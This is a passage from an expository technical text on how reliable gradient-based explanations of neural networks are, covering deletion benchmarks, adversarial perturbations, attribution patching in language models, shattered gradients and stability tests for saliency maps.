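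One drawback of retraining is that it replaces the classifier being explained. In the earlier example of two temperature sensors that always agree, suppose the classifier uses only the first. The gradient (1, 0) is then exactly right. If we delete the first sensor and retrain, the new classifier will use the second and lose no accuracy, so ROAR would count the correct explanation as a failure. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged the problem of redundant features and recommended testing many levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is gone. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are nearly copies of one another, so this may require removing most of the image. ROAR therefore measures where the images contain information about the class, which can differ from what the original classifier used.

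The retrained network can also learn from the shapes of the holes left by the removed pixels. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on the masks, black-and-white images that mark which pixels a method had selected. On CIFAR-10, it classified almost 80 per cent of images correctly using one method's masks, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full photographs. If a method selects exactly the pixels that make up a horse, removing them leaves a horse-shaped hole that the retrained network can learn to classify. The method then scores badly, because the test counts high accuracy after removal against it.

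Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the holes hard to see. It replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours, in which direct neighbours count twice as much as diagonal ones, plus a little noise. Rong and colleagues then compared deleting the most important pixels first with deleting the least important first. The two orders should rank explanation methods similarly. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed fill colour and 0.61 with the new filling. With this filling, retraining hardly changed the rankings, so they dropped it, and the time to test one method fell from 3,903 seconds to 33.

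The ROAD experiments covered variants of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a relative of DeconvNet, but not the plain gradient. They therefore cast doubt on how ROAR ranks methods, but don't show that the plain gradient deserves a better ranking. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, raised a further doubt about both tests. They altered finished maps without using the model or the data. Such changes cannot add information about the model, yet ROAR scores often improved. Blurry maps tended to do well under both ROAR and ROAD. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared seemed to remove whole objects, whereas the other methods removed scattered pixels, so some of its large advantage may come from the shape of what it removes.

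These tests are several years old, and later work has not settled the dispute. Sarpong and Commey wrote in a 2026 survey that evaluations on the same benchmarks lead to incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful to the model. The deletion results justify distrusting the plain gradient as a ranking of pixels, but they don't measure how well it predicts the effect of a specified change.

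### Small changes to many pixels

The strongest evidence for the gradient as a predictor comes from adversarial perturbations, which are small changes designed to make a classifier err. In the one-step version, the attacker computes the gradient once and moves every number in the image by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction lowers the score of the correct class:

δ = −ε · sign(∇f(x)).

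The Taylor model predicts that the score will fall by ε times the sum of the absolute values of all the derivatives. This sum can be large even if each derivative is tiny. Suppose an image has 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and every derivative of the logit has size 0.01. Moving one number across its whole range changes the logit by only about 0.01. Moving every number by 1/255 in the direction that lowers the logit makes a change too small to see, but if the prediction holds, the logit falls by 150,000 × 0.01/255 ≈ 5.9, which is normally enough to change the label.

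If each pixel changes by the same amount but in a random direction, most of the effects cancel. The typical change in the logit is then 0.01/255 times the square root of 150,000, or about 0.015, which is nearly 400 times smaller. If the gradient's signs were no better than random, the attack would have no more effect than this, so it depends on the gradient having the right sign at a great many pixels.

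Samek, Binder and colleagues saw no contradiction between these attacks and their deletion results. The arithmetic supports them, since an attack changes the whole image slightly in one specific direction, whereas deletion changes a few regions drastically in no particular direction. Ancona and colleagues similarly treated attacks as a natural use for local gradients, but argued that finding what a feature's presence contributed requires a different kind of method.

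A successful attack confirms the direction of the predicted change but not its size, because the label flips whether the logit falls by 5.9 or by 12. Checking the size requires measuring the prediction's error directly, as Qin and colleagues did. For changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the gradient predicted the log-probability well in their networks trained against attacks of four or more steps, but very badly in their networks trained against attacks of only one or two steps.

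The average curvature that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured in an ordinary Swin network suggests that the gradient reliably predicts the size of a change over only a tiny fraction of the distance that a one-step attack covers. Such attacks on ordinary networks therefore rely on the gradient's direction far beyond the distance over which the predicted size is reliable.

### Replacing activations in language models

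Research on the inner workings of language models offers a cleaner test, because researchers use the gradient to predict the effect of one specified change and can then make that change. They change activations, the lists of numbers that a model's components pass on. These components include attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream.

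Suppose we want to know which components identify the recipient in "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In activation patching, we run the model on this prompt and on a version with the names swapped. We then rerun the first prompt with one component's activation a replaced by its activation a + δ from the second, and record the change in the score, such as the difference between the logits of the two names. This gives the real effect of that component, but each component needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the components from one backward pass, as

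predicted effect = ∇ₐf · δ.

This is the Taylor model with an activation in place of the input. The difference between the two prompts determines the size of the change δ, so δ may be too large for the linear approximation to be accurate.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of the method in *AtP*. They found that the method clearly outperformed every other approximation they tried, but that it misses important components in two ways.

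The gradient's prediction can fail when attention heads saturate. These heads use a softmax to set how much weight each token gets. If a head gives one of two tokens a weight of 0.999, the slope is about 0.001, so the gradient predicts that lowering that token's attention score by 10 will reduce its weight to 0.989. The weight actually falls to 0.04. One fix is to recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. The prediction can also fail through cancellation. A component may raise the output score by one route through the network and lower it by another, and small errors in the two estimates can make the total look like zero. Randomly blocking some routes during the backward pass makes such a component less likely to be missed.

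In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared attribution patching with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about John and Mary, in eight models of up to seven billion parameters. For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.006, so the gradient was useless there as a linear predictor. One very bad estimate for a component with a huge effect can ruin a correlation, though, so many individual estimates may have been better than this suggests. Their own method, which alters the backward pass, reached 0.956 for the same layers. It also did much better than attribution patching in the residual stream, but its advantage was smaller for attention layer outputs.

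The residual stream is difficult partly because of layer normalisation, which rescales an activation to a standard size before the next component uses it. A simplified version divides a two-number activation a by its length. If a changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the normalised activation changes by (−1, 1), but the gradient at (1, 0) predicts a change of (0, 1). This is because a tiny change in the first number at that point alters only the length, which the rescaling undoes. The gradient's prediction therefore includes the new content but omits the loss of the old content.

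Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat the divisor as a constant in the backward pass, which gives exactly (−1, 1) in this example. They treat attention weights and parts of the activation functions the same way. The resulting coefficients are no longer the model's derivatives, so they are wrong for infinitesimal changes. But they predicted the effects of the real replacements better than the gradient did, as one would expect if the gradient's errors come from extending a correct local slope over a large distance.

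### How large the errors are, and what corrects them

A correlation doesn't measure how far off the estimates are. Zhang and Wang (2026) measured this in *When Attribution Patching Lies* for 14 combinations of model and task, with models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest real effects, they divided the average error of the estimates by the range of the real effects. The result ran from 7 to 69 per cent. The 7 per cent is for a Gemma model on a task that requires a two-digit number to be a single token. The paper says this isn't the case in Gemma, so the next-lowest figure, 15 per cent, is a safer lower end.

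Model size made little difference on the task with the two names, where the error was 18 per cent for the smallest model and 20 per cent for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The task mattered more, with errors of 15 to 22 per cent for the names and 42 to 69 per cent for recalling facts. But the change to the prompt also differed between the tasks. Zhang and Wang swapped names in the first and put in a random token in the second, and the random token may push the activations much further.

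Zhang and Wang traced the error to curvature in the rest of the network, between the component and the output. Some earlier fixes had used the curvature of the component itself, but in three families of models the two curvatures differed by factors of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature produced errors above 750 per cent. Zhang and Wang recommend adding the second-order Taylor term, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the Hessian of the score with respect to the activation. This requires one more backward pass per component. For large changes, they split δ into several steps and recompute the gradient and the curvature at each.

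| Task and model | Gradient alone | With curvature, one step | With curvature, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Names, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Names, Pythia 410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Larger number, GPT-2 | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Facts, Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Facts, Gemma 2 9B | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

In the first two rows, curvature accounts for most of the error. In the third, the change is so large that a single correction overshoots and makes the estimate worse, as a Taylor series can do far from its starting point.

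The last two rows are harder to explain. If the score is smooth, adding up the gradient over ever smaller steps from a to a + δ must give the real effect exactly, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. But on factual recall in Pythia, the five-step correction left an error of 64.4 per cent, and integrated gradients with ten steps left 63.9. For Qwen the figures were 32.1 and 32.0. Two different methods of following the path gave nearly the same result, far from the real replacement's effect. This suggests something other than curvature contributes to the error on these tasks, perhaps a mismatch between the change the estimates assume and the one the patching makes. Until someone finds the cause, these large errors are poor evidence about how far a gradient can be trusted.

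Gradient estimates can also get the size of effects wrong but still rank them well. On factual recall in the smaller Gemma model, the error was 52 per cent, yet the gradient ranked the attention heads better than in any other case Zhang and Wang report, with a rank correlation of 0.72. On the task with the names in GPT-2, it identified 19 of the 20 most important heads.

The gradient's estimates for individual heads can still be badly wrong. For one head that detects repeated tokens, the gradient underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, though its real effect ranked 7th. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the gradient's estimate, and flag the estimate if the ratio is above 0.3. For this head the ratio was 1.32, and the correction moved the head up to 12th. In tests on Pythia, this check flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that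 were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the estimates it flagged were off by that much.

One extra run of the model, with the activation replaced, is enough to expose a false alarm. Misses are more dangerous because nobody checks a component that the gradient ranks near the bottom. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues proposed a test for misses. They use the gradient to set aside the components with large effects, then replace random subsets of the rest and measure the real change in the score. From many such subsets, they can calculate a statistical upper limit on the effect of any component that the gradient missed.

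## Why nearby inputs can have very different gradients

If the gradient stayed constant along the path from the old input to the new one, the Taylor model would predict the effect of the change exactly. So when the prediction is wrong, the gradient must vary somewhere along that path. In the trained language models that Zhang and Wang studied, the main error in gradient estimates came from non-linearities downstream of the replaced activation, so the gradient must change between the old activation and the new one. But those activations may be far apart, and the claim that gradients are unstable is about nearby inputs.

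### A small ripple with a steep slope

The function f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(100x) stays within 0.1 of x. Its derivative is 1 + 10 cos(100x), which is 11 at x = 0 and −9 at x = π/100 ≈ 0.031. The derivative is negative at about 47 per cent of inputs, even though the function rises by about 1 per unit over any long stretch.

As with the finer ripple on the logistic score, the steepness is the height times the frequency, here 0.1 × 100 = 10. A ripple with half the height and four times the frequency would stay closer to the line but be twice as steep. Two functions can therefore be arbitrarily close while their gradients are arbitrarily far apart. With several features, a ripple can also change which feature seems to matter most. The score x₁ + 0.1 sin(100x₂) stays within 0.1 of x₁, but its gradient at the origin is (1, 10).

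Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, use Fourier analysis to offer one reason why plain gradient maps look scattered. A function can be written as a sum of waves, and differentiating it multiplies each wave's height by its frequency. A wave with a hundredth of another's height but a thousand times its frequency therefore contributes ten times as much to the slope. The argument applies to any function that contains such waves, but it can't show whether a particular classifier does.

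### What training on labels leaves free

The usual training loss depends on the classifier only through its probabilities at the training inputs. Suppose those inputs lie at the multiples of π/100. The ripple is zero at each of them, so f(x) and the plain line x have the same loss, even though the slope of f alternates between 11 and −9 from one training input to the next. Accuracy on new inputs also barely distinguishes the two functions. If the classifier assigns the positive class when the score is above 0, they can disagree about a label only within 0.1 of the boundary.

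The training data do constrain *average* slopes. If a function is within ε of the correct value at two inputs a distance h apart, its average slope between them is wrong by at most 2ε/h. For ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.2 when h = 1 and 20 when h = 0.01. Fitting the data therefore constrains the average slope fairly well over large distances but hardly at all over small ones.

As an extreme case, suppose one pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. Training adjusts each weight attached to that pixel in proportion to the pixel's value, so these weights keep their random starting values unless training also shrinks all weights. The derivative with respect to the pixel depends on these leftover weights. The same is true of any direction at right angles to all the training inputs. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) proves that if two simple two-layer networks start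 from different random weights and train in the same way, the parts of their gradients that point away from the data are almost uncorrelated, even at the same input. For comparison, two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01 in magnitude, where 1 means the same direction.

Training partly constrains the derivatives. A unit in the first layer computes w·x, a weighted sum of the inputs. By the chain rule, the score's derivative with respect to the weights w is x times a backward signal, and its derivative with respect to the input through this unit is w times the same signal. A network that is insensitive to its first-layer weights should therefore tend to be insensitive to its inputs too. Consistent with this, *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the two kinds of gradient grew and shrank together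 across networks trained with different step sizes and batch sizes, including a 14-layer network trained on part of CIFAR-100. This constrains only the average size of the gradient, so gradients of modest size can still point in unrelated directions at neighbouring inputs.

### Curvature limits the change, except at kinks

For a smooth score, the Hessian H determines how fast the gradient changes. Moving along the line from x to x + δ, the gradient changes at the rate H(x + tδ)δ, so

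∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) = ∫₀¹ H(x + tδ)δ dt.

If the curvature is at most M, in the sense that ‖Hv‖ ≤ M‖v‖ for every vector v and at every point on the line, then the integral is no longer than M‖δ‖, and

‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ M‖δ‖.

This M must bound more than the M in the Taylor error bound, which had to bound only the curvature along the direction of the change. For the score x₁ + x₂ + 5x₁x₂, the gradient at (0, 0) predicts the score at (0.5, 0) exactly. But the gradient itself changes from (1, 1) to (1, 3.5) between those points, because raising x₁ makes the score more sensitive to x₂. Here M = 5, so the bound allows a change of at most 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, which is how much the gradient changes.

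When M is small, the bound guarantees that nearby inputs have similar gradients. The curvature of the logistic function never exceeds 0.097, so a step of 0.01 changes its gradient by less than 0.001. For the rippled line, M is 1,000, so the bound over a distance of π/100 is about 31, and the gradient actually changes by 20.

Like the bound on the Taylor error, this bound does not apply to ReLU networks. Their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so integrating the Hessian misses the jumps in the gradient at the kinks. Increasing M would not help, because the derivative of max(0, x) jumps from 0 to 1 over an arbitrarily short distance.

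In the small ReLU network from the backpropagation example, the inputs (2.01, 2) and (1.99, 2) lie on either side of the crease where the second unit switches off. Their scores are 6.04 and 5.94, but their gradients are (4, −5) and (6, −3). The gradients differ by (2, 2) because crossing the crease removes the second unit's entire contribution at once.

Max-pooling also has kinks. Suppose it takes the largest of four neighbouring values, 0.50, 0.49, 0.30 and 0.20. The output is 0.50, and its derivative is 1 for the first value and 0 for the others. If the second value rises to 0.51, the output rises by only 0.01, but the derivative becomes 0 for the first value and 1 for the second.

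### Shattered gradients

A deep network has many kinks, and their effects can compound from layer to layer. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), using a network with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. They gave it random weights and computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2, about 0.016 apart.

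With one hidden layer, each unit computes max(0, x − bᵢ), and the output is the sum of these values weighted by wᵢ. The derivative at x is then the sum of the wᵢ for all units with bᵢ < x. Each time x rises past a threshold bᵢ, another random weight is added to the sum, so the derivative follows a random walk. Neighbouring inputs share most of the terms in the sum, so their derivatives are similar. With 24 layers, the plot of the derivative looked like white noise, in which the value at one input doesn't help predict the value at the next.

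The proof counts paths through the network. A path consists of one unit from each of L layers, and it is active if every unit on it is active, meaning that the unit's weighted sum is positive. The derivative is the sum, over all active paths, of the product of the weights along each path. Since the weights are random, independent and zero on average, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated. The gradients at two inputs are therefore correlated only through *co-active* paths, those that are active for both inputs.

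Suppose each layer has N units, each input activates half of them, and a quarter are active for both inputs. That is what independent coin flips would give. Of the Nᴸ paths, (N/2)ᴸ are active for each input and (N/4)ᴸ for both. The correlation is the ratio of these counts,

(N/4)ᴸ / (N/2)ᴸ = 1/2ᴸ.

For example, with two layers of four units, each input has four active paths and the inputs share one, so the correlation is 1/4.

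This result is about typical pairs of inputs, but two very close inputs will share more than half of their active units. If they share a fraction c in each layer, the same counting argument gives a correlation of cᴸ between their gradients after L layers. For c = 0.99, the correlation is 0.90 after 10 layers and 0.61 after 50. For c = 0.9, it is 0.35 after 10 layers and 0.005 after 50. In a deep network, a small difference in which units are active therefore becomes a large difference between gradients.

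Residual networks weaken the effect because each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, so a path can skip layers. Each layer then multiplies the variance of the gradient by 1 + 1 and the covariance between the gradients at two inputs by 1 + ½, so their correlation after L layers is (3/4)ᴸ, which still shrinks exponentially. With batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread, the running total grows with depth while each new addition stays the same size, so each later layer has less effect. The factors for layer l become 1 + 1/l and 1 + 1/(2l), and the correlation shrinks only as 1/√L. Engineers sometimes also multiply each addition by a constant β between 0.1 and 0.3, and the correlation is then about 1/(β√L) for very deep networks.

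| Type of network | 10 layers | 50 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Residual, no batch normalisation | 0.06 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The last row comes from the full product of the factors. At β = 0.1 and 100 layers, the short formula would give a correlation of 1, so it isn't accurate at that depth.

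Batch normalisation has the opposite effect in plain networks. It makes most units active for about half of the inputs, as the proof assumes. Without it, most units in the deep layers are always active or always inactive, and a unit that never switches creates no kinks. Balduzzi and colleagues also checked convolutional networks on batches of 256 CIFAR-10 photographs. In two-layer networks, the gradients of different photographs had a visible pattern of similarities. The pattern was absent in a plain 50-layer network but present in a residual one.

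These results hold at initialisation, when the weights are random. Balduzzi and colleagues state that shattering should decrease during training, and leave its effect on training as an open problem. They wanted to know why deep networks are hard to train, and their evidence on this is good. With starting weights that made the network exactly linear initially, plain networks of almost 200 layers trained about as well as residual ones. But people explain classifiers after training, and 1/2ᴸ is not an estimate of how much a trained classifier's gradients differ. Papers on explanation nevertheless cite the result to explain noise in gradient maps. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues, 2026) is one example.

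### Gradients of trained networks

Direct evidence from trained networks is more limited than the theory. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved one image in a straight line towards a copy with a little random noise added. The two ends looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image in between correctly. Along the way, the derivatives with respect to one pixel's red, green and blue values fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest entry of the gradient. This is clear instability in a trained classifier, but the result covers only one pixel of one image.

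Essafouri and colleagues found something similar in a weather-forecasting network. They added random noise to one of its input fields, which changed the forecast by only about 1 per cent but visibly altered the gradient map. The large entries mostly moved to nearby places instead of growing or shrinking where they were. They attribute such shifts in convolutional networks to max-pooling, where noise can change which value is the largest.

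For transformers, they attribute the instability to attention. The weights that a model gives to its tokens also appear as factors in the gradient, so when noise shifts attention from one token to another, the gradient changes too. They add that no single constant limits how fast attention can change across all possible inputs. This point is weaker than it may seem, because attention is a smooth function and so has such a limit on any bounded range of inputs. Whether that limit is large at realistic inputs has to be measured.

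Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how grainy the gradient maps of trained networks are, using average spatial frequency, which is high when neighbouring pixels have very different values. They trained small convolutional networks that differed only in how sharply the ReLU bends. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, replacing the kink with a smooth bend cut the average frequency from 0.39 to 0.20 on their scale. The frequency also fell on the other data sets. In vision transformers, it was slightly higher with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU (0.25 versus 0.24), so kinks in the units can't be the main source of grain there.

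Some of these findings seem to contradict the theory of shattering. Depth had little effect on the grain, skip connections had only a slight one, and batch normalisation made it much worse. Mehrpanah and colleagues regard the skip-connection result as a conflict that still needs an explanation. But Balduzzi and colleagues compared gradients at different inputs, whereas spatial frequency describes how neighbouring pixels differ within one map. Grain alone is not evidence of instability, because a linear classifier with irregular weights has a very grainy map that is exactly the same for every input.

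### The dispute over noisy saliency maps

Saliency maps of photographs often have bright pixels scattered over places that look irrelevant, such as a plain background. Smilkov and colleagues suggested that the network may really depend on these pixels, or that the scatter may come from "essentially meaningless local variations in partial derivatives". They favoured the second explanation because typical training gives no reason to expect smooth derivatives, but they called it a conjecture.

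Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) tried to refute the first reading in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images after covering the upper left corner of each with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixel values. The patch carried no information about the class, and test accuracy hardly changed, yet the saliency maps were not zero there. They concluded that the maps can be misleading. They think irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs along with relevant ones and affect the gradient. To support this, they blanked out parts of the network's internal activations for 100 images. Blanking the parts that corresponded to the object reduced the network's preference for the correct class more than blanking the background did, although the network passed on both.

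The experiment shows that the patch is irrelevant to the task, but the network's score can still depend on it. If the derivative of the score with respect to a patch pixel isn't zero, a small change to that pixel changes the score. In the version of the experiment with numerical results, Kim and colleagues used the same patch for all images, so the patch never varied during training and the loss did not penalize sensitivity to it. This evidence suggests that the map accurately described a sensitivity the network should not have had.

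The architecture gives a stronger reason to suspect an artefact. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) traced much of the grain in ResNet-50 to max-pooling, which produces a checkerboard pattern by sending the whole backward signal to one position in each window. The grain increased at each max-pooling step, and replacing max-pooling with averaging, which divides the signal evenly, greatly reduced it. An untrained network showed much the same increase, so this part of the grain can't represent anything the network has learned.

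Muzellec and colleagues then removed the fine detail from the gradient and used the rest to predict changes in the network's output. The predictions were almost as accurate as those from the full gradient, and much better than those from a zero gradient or one with its entries shuffled. ConvNeXt (another convolutional network) and a vision transformer gave similar results. This is good evidence that the fine detail adds little when predicting the effect of the input changes they tried, but that can't be true of all input changes. If g is the removed part of the gradient and δ is the change to the input, the two predictions differ by g·δ, which is near zero when δ varies smoothly across the image but large when δ follows the pattern of g.

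Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that grain in the map faithfully reflects sharp transitions in the function the network has learned, and that smoothing the map explains a different, smoother function. They also found that networks with smoother activation functions than ReLU reached lower accuracy on Imagenette, which is expected if fine detail helps with classification. But they acknowledge that ReLU networks have better-tested starting weights and generally train better, which could also account for the gap. Their proof that sharp transitions cause grain relies on a linear approximation around a single sharp change, so it is more a plausible mechanism than a measurement.

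The max-pooling example shows how both sides can be right. With the values 0.50 and 0.49, the gradient gives the second one no weight. That is correct if the second value rises by 0.005, because the output stays at 0.50, but wrong if it rises by 0.05, because the output becomes 0.54. The checkerboard therefore accurately shows how the network responds to tiny changes, but it poorly predicts the response to slightly larger ones. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, support this account. They left the network's predictions unchanged but replaced the abrupt switches in the backward pass with gradual ones. Across three image networks, their maps did better than the corresponding gradient methods in 46 of 60 comparisons of faithfulness, stability and localisation. For a ReLU network, though, the result is no longer the derivative of the score,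 so it is no longer exact for infinitesimal changes.

Adversarial attacks could be used to test how far the gradient's fine detail can be trusted. The one-step attack needs the gradient to have the right sign at many pixels, but the smooth part of the gradient might be enough for that. A test of the fine detail, g, would therefore build the attack from g alone, with δ = −ε · sign(g). The gradient then predicts that the score will fall by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values in g. If the score falls by about that much, the classifier is sensitive to the fine detail for changes of size ε. If the score hardly moves, the fine detail describes only the effect of smaller changes.

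## Testing whether an explanation is stable

To test whether an explanation is stable, an analyst changes something that seems not to matter and measures how much the explanation changes. The mildest test is to add random noise to the input. In harsher tests, the analyst searches for the small change to the input that alters the explanation most, or for one that produces an explanation chosen in advance. The analyst can also keep the input fixed and retrain the classifier.

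### Random noise

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. They made each pixel randomly lighter or darker by 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, then checked how many of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels in the saliency map were still in the top 1,000. On average fewer than 30 per cent were, although the predicted labels stayed the same. This held for the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which divides the score among the pixels by comparing the image with a reference image.

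For comparison, two unrelated rankings of about 50,000 pixels would share about 2 per cent of their top 1,000. The measure is strict, because a bright pixel counts as lost even if the pixel next to it takes its place. Ghorbani and colleagues noticed that random noise changed the maps in small patches but left their overall shape mostly intact. Noise of this size is therefore a bigger problem for someone who reads individual pixels than for someone who only wants to know which region is bright.

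*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes earlier tests that added noise to tabular data by shuffling values at random or replacing them with the median. These changes to the input may be large, in which case a change in the explanation doesn't prove instability.

### The largest change nearby

Random noise usually misses the worst direction. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, therefore proposed searching around an input x for the point x′ where the explanation e changes most in proportion to the distance moved:

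L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x.

They call this a local Lipschitz estimate, after the mathematical term for a limit on how fast a function can change. If the features are categorical, they compare x only with examples from the test set within ε of it.

In one case the search altered a photograph of a bull mastiff so slightly that a person could hardly see the change. The network's probability for that breed fell from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the gradient map looked very different. Each search requires computing up to 200 explanations, so the test covered only a few photographs of this size, along with 100 handwritten digits.

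None of the methods tested on the digits was robust, but the gradient-based ones were more stable than LIME and other methods that rerun the classifier on altered inputs. This counts against a simple reading of the objection about a domain of size zero, because LIME fits its linear model over a neighbourhood of definite size and was still less stable. On images, LIME switches whole segments on and off, which makes it sensitive for a reason unrelated to the size of the domain.

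The estimate is flawed when the explanation is the gradient of a ReLU network. In the small ReLU network, the gradients at (2.01, 2) and (1.99, 2), on either side of a crease, differ by a vector of length 2.83. The inputs are 0.02 apart, so the ratio is 141. For inputs ten times closer together it would be 1,414, and it grows without limit as the inputs approach each other across the crease. Any finite estimate for such a neighbourhood therefore depends on how close to the crease the search got. It is safer to report the largest change in the explanation within a stated radius, without dividing by the distance.

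### Relative stability

The local Lipschitz estimate also depends on the scale of the explanation. Multiplying the score by ten multiplies the gradient, and therefore L, by ten. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) replaced the numerator with the relative change in the explanation, ‖(e(x) − e(x′))/e(x)‖, where the division is entry by entry. They proposed three denominators.

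| Measure | What it divides by |
|---|---|
| Relative input stability | Relative change in the input |
| Relative representation stability | Relative change in the activations of a hidden layer |
| Relative output stability | Change in the logits |

Each measure is the largest ratio over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Despite the names, a higher value means a less stable explanation. The denominator has a small minimum value to prevent division by zero.

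When the input x of the logistic function rises from 4 to 4.01, an increase of 0.25 per cent, its gradient falls by 0.96 per cent. The ratio for input stability is the second percentage divided by the first, or about 3.8. The ratio for output stability divides the same 0.96 per cent by the change in the difference between the logits. That difference is x itself, so it rises by 0.01 and the ratio is 0.96. The two ratios describe the same change but are not comparable, because the first divides by a relative change and the second by an absolute one.

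Using relative changes also causes problems. A rise from 1 °C to 2 °C is 100 per cent, but the same rise in kelvins is 0.36 per cent, so the choice of unit changes the input measure by a factor of about 274. A change from 0.001 to 0.002 in an entry of the explanation also counts as much as a change from 1 to 2, so the least important features have a large influence on the result.

Agarwal and colleagues tested six explanation methods and a random control on data about credit, bail and income. They made 50 small changes to each of 100 people's records. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the representation and output measures, by 12.7 per cent on average.

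### Attacks that choose the explanation

Ghorbani and colleagues also searched for image changes that would disrupt the map, still limited to 8 steps per pixel. One search reduced the map's values at the pixels where they had been highest, another moved the map's centre as far as possible, and a third increased the map's values in a chosen region. The first two reduced the overlap of the top pixels far more than random noise did, and integrated gradients was the most robust to them. In a photograph of a truck, the third search moved the map's highest values to a cloud above the truck, though the network still recognised the truck.

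Ghorbani and colleagues traced this fragility to the number of input dimensions and to non-linearity. Their simplest example is the score g(w·x), a curved function of one weighted sum. As in the one-step attack on predictions, small changes in many features can add up to a large change in the sum, which changes the gradient. But this gradient is always w multiplied by a single number, so each feature keeps the same share of the map. Because they rescaled every map to a total of 1, the example counts as stable by their standard. The bright part of a map can move only if the network combines several weighted sums.

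Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose the entire map in advance. They took a photograph x, a target map t and the network's output g(x), and adjusted a copy x′ of the photograph to reduce

‖e(x′) − t‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖².

The first term is small when the explanation resembles the target, the second is small when the output stays close to the original, and γ sets the balance between them. The search for the plain gradient took 1,500 small steps. Each step depends on how the gradient changes with the image, but between the creases of a ReLU network the gradient is constant. The search therefore used a smooth approximation of the ReLUs, and the finished image was tested on the original network.

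For each of six explanation methods, they altered 100 ImageNet photographs so that the explanation map of each, computed on the network VGG-16, would match the map of another photograph picked at random. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, and the changes to the photographs were hardly visible. Every predicted label stayed the same, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. In one demonstration a photograph of a dog received the map of a cat, and in another the map spelled out a sentence saying that it had been manipulated. The attack also worked on three other networks.

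Anyone who can alter an image slightly can choose what its gradient map shows, and Sarpong and Commey called such manipulation well documented in 2026. This attack doesn't measure how often ordinary variation between images has a similar effect, and random noise is a more relevant test of that.

### Surfaces of constant score

Dombrowski and colleagues explained the attack geometrically. Inputs with the same score form a surface, like a contour line on a hillside, and the gradient is at right angles to it. An attack that leaves the score unchanged moves the input along this surface, so the gradient can change direction only if the surface curves.

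The score f = x₁² + x₂² is constant on circles around the origin. At (0.1, 0) the score is 0.01 and the gradient is (0.2, 0), which gives all the credit to the first feature. A quarter of the way round the circle, at (0, 0.1), the score is still 0.01, but the gradient is (0, 0.2), which gives all the credit to the second. On a smaller circle, which has higher curvature, a shorter move produces the same change. A circle's curvature is 1 divided by its radius, so the curvature here is 1/0.1 = 10.

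Their theorem extends this to any number of features. Let n(x) be the gradient rescaled to length 1, let κ be the sharpest curvature of the surface in the neighbourhood, and let d be the shortest distance between two inputs *along* the surface. Then

‖n(x) − n(x′)‖ ≤ κ d(x, x′).

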